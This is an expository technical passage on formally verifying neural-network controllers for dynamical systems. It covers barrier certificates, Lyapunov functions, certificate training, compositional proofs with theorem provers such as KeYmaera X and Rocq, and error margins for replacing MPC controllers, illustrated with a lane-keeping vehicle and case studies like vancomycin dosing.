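A barrier certificate describes the set by a function B that is positive on one side of a boundary and negative on the other. It must satisfy:

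- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- in discrete time: B(g(x)) ≤ 0 wherever B(x) ≤ 0
- in continuous time: ∇B(x)·g(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The product ∇B(x)·g(x) is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) use the continuous-time version in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*.

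In discrete time, the states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant, which proves safety. In continuous time, if a trajectory from a starting state reached an unsafe one, B would be positive there, so there would be a last earlier moment at which B was 0. B would be positive immediately afterwards, so it could not have been falling at that moment, which contradicts the last condition. A discrete-time state can jump across the boundary without landing on it, so the discrete condition has to cover the whole region, not just the boundary.

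For the lane vehicle, B(x) = x² − 1 separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, since it is at most 0 for |x| ≤ 1 and at least 1.25 for |x| ≥ 1.5. With N, a step takes x to 0.2x, and B(0.2x) = 0.04x² − 1 is at most −0.96 for |x| ≤ 1. With P, a step from x = 1 gives B = 1.1² − 1 = 0.21, so the condition fails. If the vehicle moved continuously according to ẋ = 0.2x + u with u = −x, B would change at the rate 2x · (−0.8x), which is −1.6 at the boundary |x| = 1.

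The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues uses the opposite sign, with h(x) ≥ 0 for safe states, and requires ∇h(x)·g(x) ≥ −αh(x) throughout the safe region for some α > 0. The vehicle may then approach the boundary, but the closer it gets, the more slowly h is allowed to fall. If h starts at a positive value h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−αt) at time t, so it never reaches 0.

### Lyapunov functions

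A Lyapunov function V also proves that the loop settles at a resting point x\*. On an invariant set S that contains x\*, it must satisfy, for some κ between 0 and 1:

- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in S
- in discrete time: V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)
- in continuous time: ∇V(x)·g(x) ≤ −κV(x)

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value. In continuous time, the factor is e^(−κt). In both cases, V approaches 0. If V is continuous and S is closed and bounded, the state must then approach x\*, so S is part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges to x\*.

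For the lane vehicle with N, V(x) = x² falls to 0.04x² at each step, so the condition holds for any κ up to 0.96. With P, V rises to 1.21x². A Lyapunov function V also proves safety if, for some level c, V(x) ≤ c at every starting state and V(x) > c at every unsafe state. Since V never rises, the states with V(x) ≤ c form an invariant, and V − c is a discrete-time barrier certificate. With V(x) = x² and c = 1, this is the barrier x² − 1 from above.

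A barrier certificate requires less, since it can exist for a loop that never settles, such as a drone that circles a tower.

### One inequality over a box

The region V(x) < ρ is usually not a box, and requiring V to fall throughout a surrounding box would often fail even when the certificate is valid. The tutorial by Li and colleagues therefore states the condition as an alternative over the box, like the earlier one for the cruise controller:

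for all x in the box: V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

The checker evaluates this on a single computation graph. For the lane vehicle, the graph does the following:

1. It computes the command N(x).
2. It computes the next state, x⁺ = 1.2x + N(x).
3. It evaluates V at x and at x⁺. If V is a network, the graph contains it twice.
4. It outputs V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x), x⁺ and V(x).

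For a discrete-time barrier certificate, the alternative becomes "B(x) > 0 or B(g(x)) ≤ 0".

In continuous time, the graph must also include the gradient ∇V. α,β-CROWN adds nodes that compute it by the chain rule, then multiplies it by the velocity. These products are hard to bound tightly with linear functions, which makes continuous-time certificates harder to check.

*Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a sound and complete checker for certificates V that are shallow ReLU networks. Such a V is piecewise linear, so proving that it is positive takes only a finite number of evaluations, at the corners of its linear pieces.

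### Training on counterexamples

For many plants nobody can write down V or B by hand, so researchers train a network to be the certificate, often together with the controller. A common method alternates training and checking. Suppose the first candidate for the lane is B(x) = x − 1.2. It is negative on all starting states and positive for x ≥ 1.5, but the checker returns the counterexample x = −1.5, an unsafe state where B is −2.7. After retraining with this point, the candidate might become

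B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.2,

which equals |x| − 1.2 and satisfies all the discrete-time conditions with N.

This method needs a good first candidate. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, therefore precede it with another training stage. They train V to approximate a function that is 0 at the resting point and rises to 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. One such function is

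tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs over the whole trajectory (with x\* = 0). It is small for trajectories that settle quickly, and equals 1 if the integral is infinite. The current V thus indicates which states lie inside the region, and training can use states from both sides of its edge. Random sampling rarely achieves this. For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box.

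Both stages were necessary for the cart and for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Counterexample training alone never produced a working certificate. After the first stage alone, every run passed a test with simulated trajectories, but a gradient search found violations of the certificate's conditions in every run. V therefore did not prove that the controllers were good, although they may well have been.

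### Training on sets

A second approach, certified training, trains on whole regions. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it divides the box into pieces and penalises each piece where the checker's bound does not yet prove the condition. For the planar quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues go further and drop the separate check altogether. In each round, their method does the following:

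1. It encloses B's values on the unsafe set in a zonotope and adds a penalty unless the lower bound is positive.
2. It does the same for the starting set and adds a penalty if the upper bound is positive.
3. It splits the state space, discards the pieces where B cannot be 0, and adds a penalty for each remaining piece unless the upper bound on ∇B(x)·g(x) is negative.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty.

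Because the bounds are sound, a total of exactly 0 proves all three conditions, and training stops.

Set-based training succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 systems with two to nine state variables, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. It was the fastest of four tools on nine of the systems. On one system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, which alternates training and checking, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs. FOSSIL was faster on a two-variable system with an exponential term, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for set-based training.

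These results provide little evidence about neural controllers in high dimensions. The systems are differential equations with no network in the loop. For every system with more than three variables, the certificate was a single linear layer, so its boundary was flat. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried certificates with hidden layers on a four-variable system, the success rate fell from 100% to between 30% and 90%, depending on the settings.

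### Results for neural controllers

The 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues are a harder test because both the controller and V are nonlinear networks. The volumes below are averages over five training runs. Each system has its own units, so volumes cannot be compared between rows.

| System | State variables | Volume of the region | What α,β-CROWN proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | 2,947 | Convergence to a small set around the resting point | 3.6 s |
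| Pole on a cart | 4 | 306 | Convergence to a small set around the resting point | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | Only that trajectories never leave the set V ≤ 0.2 | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | Nothing | – |

Many earlier papers used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas. It took 1,480 seconds on the pendulum and returned no result on the cart. The certified region for the cart was about 330 times as large as the best earlier one, though the earlier methods worked in discrete time and within a fixed training box.

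The planar quadrotor's region of 6.6 million is only partly verified. A gradient search found no violation there, but the proof covers only a thin band at the edge of the set V ≤ 0.2, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. V falls everywhere in this band, so no trajectory can cross it outwards, but the proof does not show that trajectories inside converge. For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer searches often found states that violate the certificate's conditions.

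### The resting point

At the resting point the loop does not move, so V cannot decrease there, and a strict inequality would require 0 < 0. As printed, the continuous-time Lyapunov theorems in both the tutorial and the 2025 paper require a strict inequality at every state of the region, including the resting point, so no loop can satisfy their conditions. The non-strict version is correct but hard for a checker to prove, because the margin shrinks to zero near the resting point and the checker cannot decide any piece of the region that contains that point.

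Allowing a small tolerance lets the checker finish with a finite number of pieces. Suppose it must prove V(x⁺) − V(x) < 10⁻⁶ for the lane vehicle on [−1, 1]. It cuts the interval at 0 and then repeatedly halves the two pieces next to 0. Once those two are less than 5 millimetres wide, there are 18 pieces in total, and simple interval bounds on the two squares are enough for the proof.

What the tolerance costs depends on κ. Without κ, a loop that never moves satisfies the condition, since V(x⁺) − V(x) = 0 is below 10⁻⁶. So does x⁺ = 1.0000004x, which drifts outwards. The tutorial's first formula has this weakness, but its accompanying code adds κV(x) to the left-hand side, with κ = 0.1. The condition then gives

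V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶,

so V keeps falling until it is about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. For V(x) = x², the vehicle ends up within about 3 millimetres of the centre.

In continuous time, both papers by Li and colleagues prove that V decreases wherever its value is between c₁ and c₂, but not inside the small set V(x) ≤ c₁. Every trajectory that starts in V(x) ≤ c₂ then enters the small set in finite time and stays there, because leaving would require V to increase just outside it. The proof does not determine how the state moves inside the small set.

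Wei and colleagues exclude a ball instead, because a disturbance can keep the state from settling exactly. Trajectories may leave this ball again, so the guaranteed final distance can be larger than its radius. For example, if V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂² and the ball has radius 0.1, V can reach 1 inside the ball. The set V(x) ≤ 1 extends to x₁ = 1, so the guaranteed final distance is ten times the radius. Their checker can also report success when an inequality fails by up to a chosen δ, so the engineer must require a rate of decrease greater than δ outside the ball.

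A more basic mistake is to choose as x\* a point where the loop does not rest. If N returned 0.01 instead of 0 at the centre, the vehicle would settle 1.25 centimetres to one side. Li and colleagues (2025) report that two earlier methods made this kind of mistake, so their convergence proofs were unsound. The controllers that Li and colleagues use subtract the network's output at x\* and add back the command that holds the plant still, so the loop rests at x\* by construction.

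### Regions that trajectories can leave

Even if V falls throughout a box, a trajectory may leave the box and enter a region where V has not been checked. In discrete time, requiring g(x) to stay in the box prevents this. In continuous time, the velocity must point inwards or along the face wherever the region V(x) ≤ c₂ touches a face of the box.

This second condition can be impossible to satisfy on part of the box's edge. For example, let the state be a position p and a speed v, with ṗ = v and |p| ≤ 1. At p = 1, any positive speed carries the state out of the box whatever the controller does, so V has to exceed c₂ there. A box that fits the desired region too tightly can therefore make the proof fail. The two-stage method avoids this by enlarging its training box to include the states that converging trajectories pass through.

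Barrier certificates have the same gap if their conditions hold only on a bounded state space. In one benchmark used by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, the state space is a box that ends at x₂ = 4. The variable x₂ follows ẋ₂ = x₂ and starts between 2.7 and 3.3, so every trajectory leaves the box within 0.4 time units. Leaving is harmless here because x₂ keeps growing and the unsafe states lie below the starting set. In another system, a trajectory could leave the box, turn round and re-enter on the unsafe side. Proving that B is positive along the whole edge of the box rules out such a re-entry.

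### Input limits

A certificate is valid only for commands that the actuator can deliver. Suppose the lane vehicle's steering command cannot exceed 0.1 in magnitude. From x = 0.5, the largest command gives a next position of 1.2 · 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the vehicle stays where it is, and from any point further out it drifts away. The region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 0.5, and no other controller with this limit could enlarge it.

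The checked graph therefore has to include the limit on the network's output. Wei and colleagues clip the output, while the two-stage method keeps it within a chosen range by passing it through tanh. With a smaller torque limit, the size of the pendulum's certified region fell from 2,947 to 1,169.

The condition for a control barrier function requires only that some permitted command keep the state safe. If the plant's equation is linear in the command and the permitted commands form a flat-sided region, the checker needs to try only the region's corners. Meeting this condition does not prove that the network chooses a safe command. To verify a given controller, the engineer must put its actual output into the condition.

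### Growth with dimension

Wei and colleagues derive a worst-case limit on the number of pieces that branch and bound needs with n state variables. For a cube with sides of length 2, a function whose slope is at most 1 and an accuracy of 0.01, this limit is proportional to (200√n)ⁿ, which is 80,000 for two variables and about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for six. Their checker usually needs far fewer pieces, because it also uses bounds on second and third derivatives, and the error of these bounds shrinks much faster than the pieces do.

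Other methods also fail as systems grow. *SCORE* (2026) tested several on a stable linear system of adjustable size. Neural certificates checked by SMT solvers failed beyond two variables, and sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomial certificates, failed at 20. The paper's own statistical method handled 500 variables but gives no formal proof. These failures come from the methods rather than the system, since standard linear algebra provides a quadratic Lyapunov function for any stable linear system.

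A polynomial cannot always replace a neural certificate, because some systems converge from every starting state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) trains a neural certificate for one such system, but describes high-dimensional certificates as a challenge for both dReal and α,β-CROWN. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each vehicle or robot in a group its own certificate, because a single certificate for the group would take every agent's state as input.

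### When a finite horizon is better

A finite-horizon proof needs no certificate, and failing to find a certificate does not show that a loop is unsafe. Reachability can also succeed on larger systems. CORA verified a 12-variable quadrotor, for example, although with a different controller and an easier claim than convergence from a large region. Landing and docking end after a known time, so a finite-horizon proof can cover the whole task. The unsafe states may also change during the task, which a certificate that depends only on the state cannot express.

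Some disturbances rule out safety for unlimited time. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if Gaussian noise acts at every step, a trajectory will almost surely leave any bounded safe set eventually. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres pushes the lane vehicle at every step. With N, the vehicle is outside its lane in about one step per million in the long run, so it will eventually leave. Over fifty steps, however, the probability of leaving is below one in 10,000, which may be acceptable. If the disturbance never exceeds 0.5 metres, the interval [−1, 1] remains an invariant, since 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which is less than 1.

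Cruise control or an insulin pump may run for hours or years, so any time horizon chosen for a safety proof is arbitrary. Checking a certificate takes the same amount of computation however long the system runs, and a second tool can check the same certificate independently.

An engineer can also combine the two approaches. A forward analysis proves that every trajectory from the starting set avoids the unsafe states up to some step and is inside a small invariant at that step. The invariant then proves safety for all later times. The certificate has to hold only near the resting point, where the plant is often almost linear, and the forward analysis can stop once all trajectories are in the invariant.

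## Splitting the closed-loop proof in two

The certificate checks above put the plant and the network into a single query. An engineer can also divide the proof between two tools. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a human-guided proof, handles the plant, and a network checker handles the network. The link between them is a condition ψ on the network alone, chosen so that every controller that satisfies ψ keeps the plant safe. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the two halves as

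ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

N is the actual network, and f is any controller. W is the model of the physical world, S is the ordinary software around the network, and Φ is the safety requirement. The first half is a condition on a single network and involves no plant or time horizon. The second half doesn't contain the network's weights, so its proof remains valid if the network changes. Together, the two halves imply that the closed loop with N satisfies Φ.

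S is easy to overlook. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) examines a highway simulator in which the network's "brake" output only lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A simple controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore responded to "brake" by accelerating to 15. A safety proof that assumes "brake" slows the car does not apply to this software.

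### The lane vehicle in two halves

For the lane vehicle, ψ can be the earlier lane condition with a looser limit:

for all x with |x| ≤ 1: |f(x) + x| ≤ 0.8.

By the same calculation as before, the next position is at most 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 metre from the centre. Every controller that satisfies ψ therefore keeps the vehicle within 1 metre forever, and this half of the proof requires no reasoning about ReLUs.

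A network checker can verify the other half. N and M still pass, and the unsafe controller P still fails. The limit of 0.6 would also be enough, but 0.8 is the largest constant for which the argument works, so it rejects fewer networks.

### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues' main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step, the wind speed w changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its own velocity v plus the new wind speed. A sensor then measures the position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the new reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and its output is added to v. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre of the road. The condition on the network is

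for all x with |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25: |f(x) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

Its numbers come from the following argument:

1. On the road, the position p is at most 3 from the centre, so a reading is at most 3 + 0.25 = 3.25.
2. The next position is p + v + w plus a change in the wind of at most 1. If |p + v + w| < 2, the next position is therefore on the road. This inequality is the invariant.
3. The invariant must still hold after the car has moved and the network has acted. Let p′ and w′ be the new position and wind speed. The car has just moved by v + w′ = p′ − p. Once the network adds f(x) to the velocity, the quantity in the invariant becomes p′ + v + f(x) + w′ = f(x) + 2p′ − p.
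4. The network sees readings instead of true positions. The sensor errors make 2x₀ − x₁ differ from 2p′ − p by at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. This leaves a limit of 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.

The term 2x₀ − x₁ is the position the car would reach if it repeated its last move, and the network has to cancel most of that term. A car that starts at rest on the centre line in still air satisfies the invariant, so it never leaves the road.

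The derivation also shows that the sensor error must be below 2/3. At 2/3, the limit in step 4 would be 2 − 2 = 0, and no network could satisfy ψ.

### Deriving ψ from a control envelope

For larger plants, it helps to start from an existing safety proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, introduces VerSAILLE, a method that starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic. This logic describes programs that combine discrete decisions with differential equations, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in it.

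The engineer first writes a control envelope, which lists the permitted commands for each state, and proves that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. A procedure called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a controller monitor, a formula that tests whether a given command is permitted. The condition on the network is

invariant ⇒ controller monitor.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a car at position p > 0 that must never reach 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any velocity that keeps the car at a positive position for the next T seconds, so ψ is

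p > 0 ⇒ p + Tv > 0.

For the lane vehicle, the same method gives |x| ≤ 1 ⇒ |1.2x + f(x)| ≤ 1, which is slightly more permissive than the condition with 0.8.

To justify the transfer, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a program in the logic. They prove that if a sound checker finds no state where the invariant holds but the monitor's condition does not, every action of this program lies within the envelope. The envelope's safety guarantee then also holds for the loop with the network.

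### Mosaic and vertical collision avoidance

Monitors for realistic plants are rarely linear. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, for instance, and most network checkers accept only linear conditions. VerSAILLE's companion algorithm, Mosaic, extends such checkers to polynomial conditions on ReLU networks:

1. It encloses each polynomial between piecewise-linear bounds.
2. It divides the input space into regions where the condition becomes an ordinary linear query.
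3. It runs a network checker on each region. A counterexample comes with a set of surrounding inputs for which the same ReLUs are active, so the network is linear on that set.
4. An SMT solver searches this set for a violation of the original polynomial condition. The solver has to handle only the network's few inputs instead of all its neurons.

The last step removes false counterexamples and makes the method complete. The division into regions also reduces the number of queries. Mosaic produced about 19,000 for the collision-avoidance condition below, whereas expanding that condition in the obvious way could have produced 39 trillion.

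Teuber and colleagues applied both methods to a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has a separate 270-ReLU network for each previous advisory. They took the envelope from an earlier proof about airborne collision avoidance and considered intruders in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds left before a near collision.

Two of the eight networks passed, the ones for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". The proofs took 21 and 17 minutes, and the first succeeded only because of step 4. The other six networks failed. For each of these, the tool took 2 to 83 minutes to find the first violation and 3.7 to 5.5 hours to produce a complete list. The lists contain between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violating inputs. In one encounter, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at that rate, and a near collision follows six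 seconds later.

The two proofs have a narrow scope. They leave out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations for these two networks too. The system also changes networks whenever the advisory changes, so a pilot who starts with advice from a verified network may soon be following advice from a faulty one.

Prebet and colleagues used the same approach for a car that follows another car on a highway. Their ψ always permits braking, but it permits coasting or accelerating only if the car could still stop in time after another T seconds, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. They proved the plant half once and checked ψ on two networks. Both failed, and the simulator's default setting produced 538 crashes for the first network and 4,852 for the second. These are counts of examples, not accident rates, so they don't show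 which network is safer.

### Vehicle and the four theorem provers

In VerSAILLE, the theorem that connects the two halves exists only on paper. Vehicle, the specification language that compiles conditions into VNN-LIB queries, makes this connection in software. From a single specification of ψ, it generates a training objective, queries for the network checker Marabou and a statement for a theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues connected it to the provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and completed the crosswind proof in all four.

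The provers never receive the network's weights, because earlier attempts to load trained networks into provers had trouble with the networks' size. A prover instead receives a function with unknown contents and an axiom that this function satisfies ψ. With Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can also compare a hash of the network file with the one it recorded during verification, to detect later changes to the file. The links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra lack this check.

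The choice of prover matters when the plant is continuous. Agda's standard library has no real numbers, so Vehicle uses rational numbers there, whereas Rocq has extensive libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. Vehicle's main restriction is that ψ must be linear, because Marabou requires it. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks that VerSAILLE-style proofs had covered need nonlinear conditions, so Daggitt and colleagues did not redo them.

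### A network that doses an antibiotic

Daggitt and colleagues also used Rocq for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes the same case study in more clinical detail. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Its five inputs are the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit C.

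In the model, the concentration from a single dose D rises as the body absorbs the drug, peaks and then falls. If kₐ is the absorption rate, kₑ the elimination rate and V the volume of blood, the peak occurs at time

t\* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ)

and has height (D/V) · e^(−kₑt\*). Suppose the doses are at least t\* apart. When a new dose is due, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the drug from these doses can only decline. The new dose adds at most its own peak to the current concentration c. This leads to the condition

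for all c from 0 to C: c + (f(c)/V) · e^(−kₑt\*) ≤ C.

Here f(c) is the dose the network outputs for any fixed values of its other four inputs within their permitted ranges. Induction over the doses then proves the requirement for unlimited time. The plant is nonlinear, but ψ is linear in c and f(c) because the peak is proportional to the dose.

The exponential is usually irrational, so Sirman and colleagues gave Vehicle fractions just above and below the exact values and proved in Rocq that these bounds were correct. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, which appear when Vehicle negates a "≤", so the researchers made ψ slightly stricter. Up to 99% of the limit, the predicted peak must stay strictly below C. Above 99%, the network's output must be smaller than a tiny ε, and an output that small counts as no dose.

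Marabou verified the network, and the Rocq proof took about 1,200 lines. The proof about the plant holds for any unequal positive kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou's check covers only one set of these constants at a time. A patient with different constants requires a new check but not a new proof.

The theorem is also weaker than the requirement because its total concentration includes only the doses that the network has given. Any vancomycin already in the patient's blood influences the first dose but is missing from the total. The argument should extend to this leftover drug, provided it only declines and each later reading includes it, but this would need a new theorem.

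A network that gives almost no vancomycin can satisfy the condition, so satisfying it does not mean the treatment works. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients.

### Letting the tool find the condition

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate the search for the link between the two halves. The engineer supplies a candidate invariant, and the tool looks for a bridge, a relation between states x and commands u that satisfies two conditions:

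- If x is in the invariant and u = N(x), then (x, u) is in the bridge.
- If (x, u) is in the bridge, then the next state is in the invariant.

A network checker handles the first condition and an SMT solver handles the second. A bridge that limits only the commands is usually too weak because it treats position and command as independent. The earlier bound of 2.2 metres on the lane vehicle's next position arose this way. The bridge has to specify which commands are possible at each position.

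The tool therefore starts with the whole invariant and bounds the network's output there. If the solver cannot prove that every next state is in the invariant, the tool halves the region and tries again. For N, the right half of the lane goes as follows:

| Positions | N's commands | Next position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | −1 to 1.2 | Undecided, split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 0.6 | Proved |
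| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.4 to 0.7 | Proved |

The left half is a mirror image, so the bridge has four pieces. If every next state from some piece lies outside the candidate invariant, the tool reports that the candidate is not an invariant.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on controllers that guide an object through a two-dimensional maze, with and without random variation in how far each command moves it. The networks had two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons each. The tool proved 17 of the 18 candidate invariants and refuted the other, taking less than six seconds for each. When the SMT solver Z3 was given the network and plant together, it took at least 40 seconds on the smallest networks and timed out after an hour on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer.

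Splitting the proof probably has less of an advantage over a single query now. Zhou and Tripakis also tried giving the whole loop to a network checker, but checkers at the time did not support operations such as adding a network's input to its output. α,β-CROWN can now bound computation graphs with such operations directly.

A bridge is also less reusable than a condition derived from the plant, because it follows the outputs of one network. At x = 0.52, M outputs about −0.47, which is outside the range of −1 to −0.5 that N's bridge allows there. M therefore fails N's bridge, even though it easily satisfies the condition |f(x) + x| ≤ 0.8. The tool would have to construct a new bridge for M.

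### When ψ rejects a safe network

If a network violates ψ, the proof fails, but the loop may still be safe. For example, the controller f(x) = −2x violates |f(x) + x| ≤ 0.8 because |f(x) + x| is 1 at the edge. It overcorrects, but the vehicle follows x⁺ = −0.8x and settles at the centre. The controller does satisfy the more permissive condition from the envelope, |1.2x + f(x)| ≤ 1.

Even that condition rejects some safe controllers. For example,

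f(x) = −6 ReLU(x − 1) + 6 ReLU(−x − 1)

does nothing within a metre of the centre and steers back hard beyond that. The vehicle can drift to 1.2 metres but never further, so it stays clear of the unsafe set at 1.5. To accept this controller, the engineer needs the larger invariant |x| ≤ 1.2 and the condition |1.2x + f(x)| ≤ 1.2. But ψ then applies to a larger region, and a network that behaves badly only beyond 1 metre would now fail, even if it never lets the vehicle get that far.

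After a failed check, it therefore makes sense to simulate the closed loop from the counterexample. If the simulation ends in a collision and the loop can reach the counterexample state, the network needs to change. If there is no collision, a more permissive envelope or a different invariant may be enough. Prebet and colleagues also describe using the controller monitor while the system runs. The software can replace a forbidden command with a safe fallback, or choose the network's highest-ranked action among those the monitor permits. This requires no proof about the network, but the system needs a safe alternative in every state.

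Finding ψ takes the most human effort. For the lane vehicle it took one line of algebra, while the vancomycin proof required knowledge of both pharmacology and Rocq. Teuber and colleagues could build on a published envelope, but few plants have one.

Reachability tools may reduce this work. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer et al., 2025) uses one to compute an invariant set together with the commands that keep the plant inside it. These tools are fast, but they calculate with rounded numbers and nobody has formally verified their code, so KeYmaera X checks the result. To prove that one zonotope lies inside another, for example, a numerical program searches for a witness, a small set of numbers from which the prover can quickly confirm the containment. VerSAILLE needs a proved envelope of this kind as its starting point, although the paper itself does not check a neural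 network.

Splitting the proof is worthwhile mainly when a network changes often or must run indefinitely. For a controller that will never change and a task that lasts ten seconds, an ordinary reachability proof is usually less work.

### What a machine has checked

None of these methods yet produces a proof that a theorem prover has checked from end to end:

| Method | Proof about every f | Check of ψ on the network | Connection between the halves |
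|---|---|---|---|
| VerSAILLE | KeYmaera X | Mosaic, unverified | Theorem on paper |
| Vehicle | Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra | Marabou, unverified | Vehicle's compiler, unverified; the result enters the prover as an axiom or assumption |
| Bridges | Z3, unverified | Bound propagation, unverified | Theorem on paper |

The proof about the plant is the most reliable part of the first two methods, although KeYmaera X also relies on a trusted procedure for its final arithmetic. The weakest part is the check of ψ. If a bug in Marabou made it accept a network that violates ψ, Rocq would derive safety from a false axiom without warning.

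To remedy this, the network checker could export a proof for the theorem prover to check. Marabou can already produce such proofs, and Imandra has a verified program for checking them. Daggitt and colleagues plan to connect this to Vehicle. The prover would then need the network's weights to confirm the result, so the size of the network would matter again.

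## Replacing the controller in a loop already proved safe

After compressing or retraining a controller, an engineer can check the new controller against a condition ψ derived from the plant, as in the previous section, or prove that it stays close to the old one. Closeness alone does not prove safety, but the engineer can treat the difference between the two controllers as a disturbance and work out how large it can be while the old safety proof still holds.

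### The margin in the old proof

Suppose a network f replaces N in the lane vehicle, and let e(x) = f(x) − N(x). The next position is

x⁺ = 1.2x + N(x) + e(x) = 0.2x + e(x).

From any position with |x| ≤ 1, the vehicle is then at most 0.2 + |e(x)| metres from the centre. If f stays within 0.8 of N for all |x| ≤ 1, the vehicle therefore never leaves this interval. The old proof has a margin of 0.8. (The condition ψ had the same limit, because N(x) = −x.)

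If the difference is at most some smaller ε, the vehicle also settles near the centre. Each step reduces its distance from the centre to a fifth and then adds at most ε, so in the long run the distance is at most ε/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25ε. M differs from N by at most 0.1, so with M the vehicle settles within 0.125 metres of the centre. P differs from N by up to 0.9, which makes the bound on the next position 1.1 metres. The rule therefore gives no guarantee for P, and with P the vehicle does leave its lane.

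The same calculation works with a Lyapunov function V. Suppose that in the old loop V falls to at most ρV(x) at every step wherever V(x) ≤ c. Suppose also that changing the command by 1 moves the next state by at most L, and that moving the state by 1 changes V by at most K. With the new controller,

V(x⁺) ≤ ρV(x) + KLε,

so the set V(x) ≤ c is still an invariant if ε ≤ (1 − ρ)c/(KL). For the lane vehicle, V(x) = |x|, ρ = 0.2 and the other constants are 1, which gives 0.8 again.

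A larger difference does not prove that the replacement is unsafe. The controller f(x) = 0.9 − x differs from N by 0.9 everywhere. P's largest difference from N is also 0.9, so ε is the same for both controllers. With f, the vehicle follows x⁺ = 0.2x + 0.9 and settles 1.125 metres to the right of the centre, which is poor steering but well short of the unsafe set at 1.5 metres.

The rule applies only when the controller outputs a numerical command. It doesn't cover ACAS Xu, where even a small change in the scores can switch the advisory. The rule also requires a safe reference loop, and the ACAS Xu prototype's loop is not safe.

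### Networks that imitate model predictive control

Most research on this argument concerns model predictive control (MPC). At every sample, an MPC controller uses a model of the plant to find the sequence of commands over the next few steps that minimises an objective function while respecting all limits. It applies only the first command, then solves the problem again at the next sample. Control engineers can design such loops to be provably stable, but the optimisation can be too slow for a fast plant or a cheap processor, so they train a network to imitate the controller.

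Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, build the margin into the MPC controller before training the network:

1. Choose a bound η and design an MPC controller whose loop stays stable and within its limits despite any error of up to η in the command. It plans with stricter limits than the real ones, which leaves room for the error.
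2. Train a network on the controller's commands.
3. Simulate the loop with the network from random starting states. A run passes only if the network stays within η of the MPC command at every step.
4. Use Hoeffding's inequality to turn the share of passing runs into a guarantee.

The example is a chemical reactor with two state variables, which the controller must hold at an unstable resting point by adjusting the coolant flow. The flow ranges from 0 to 2, and the allowed error η is 0.0051. An earlier robust design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no training could achieve. Solving the optimisation problem took 0.71 seconds on average, seven times the sampling interval, while evaluating the network took 3 milliseconds.

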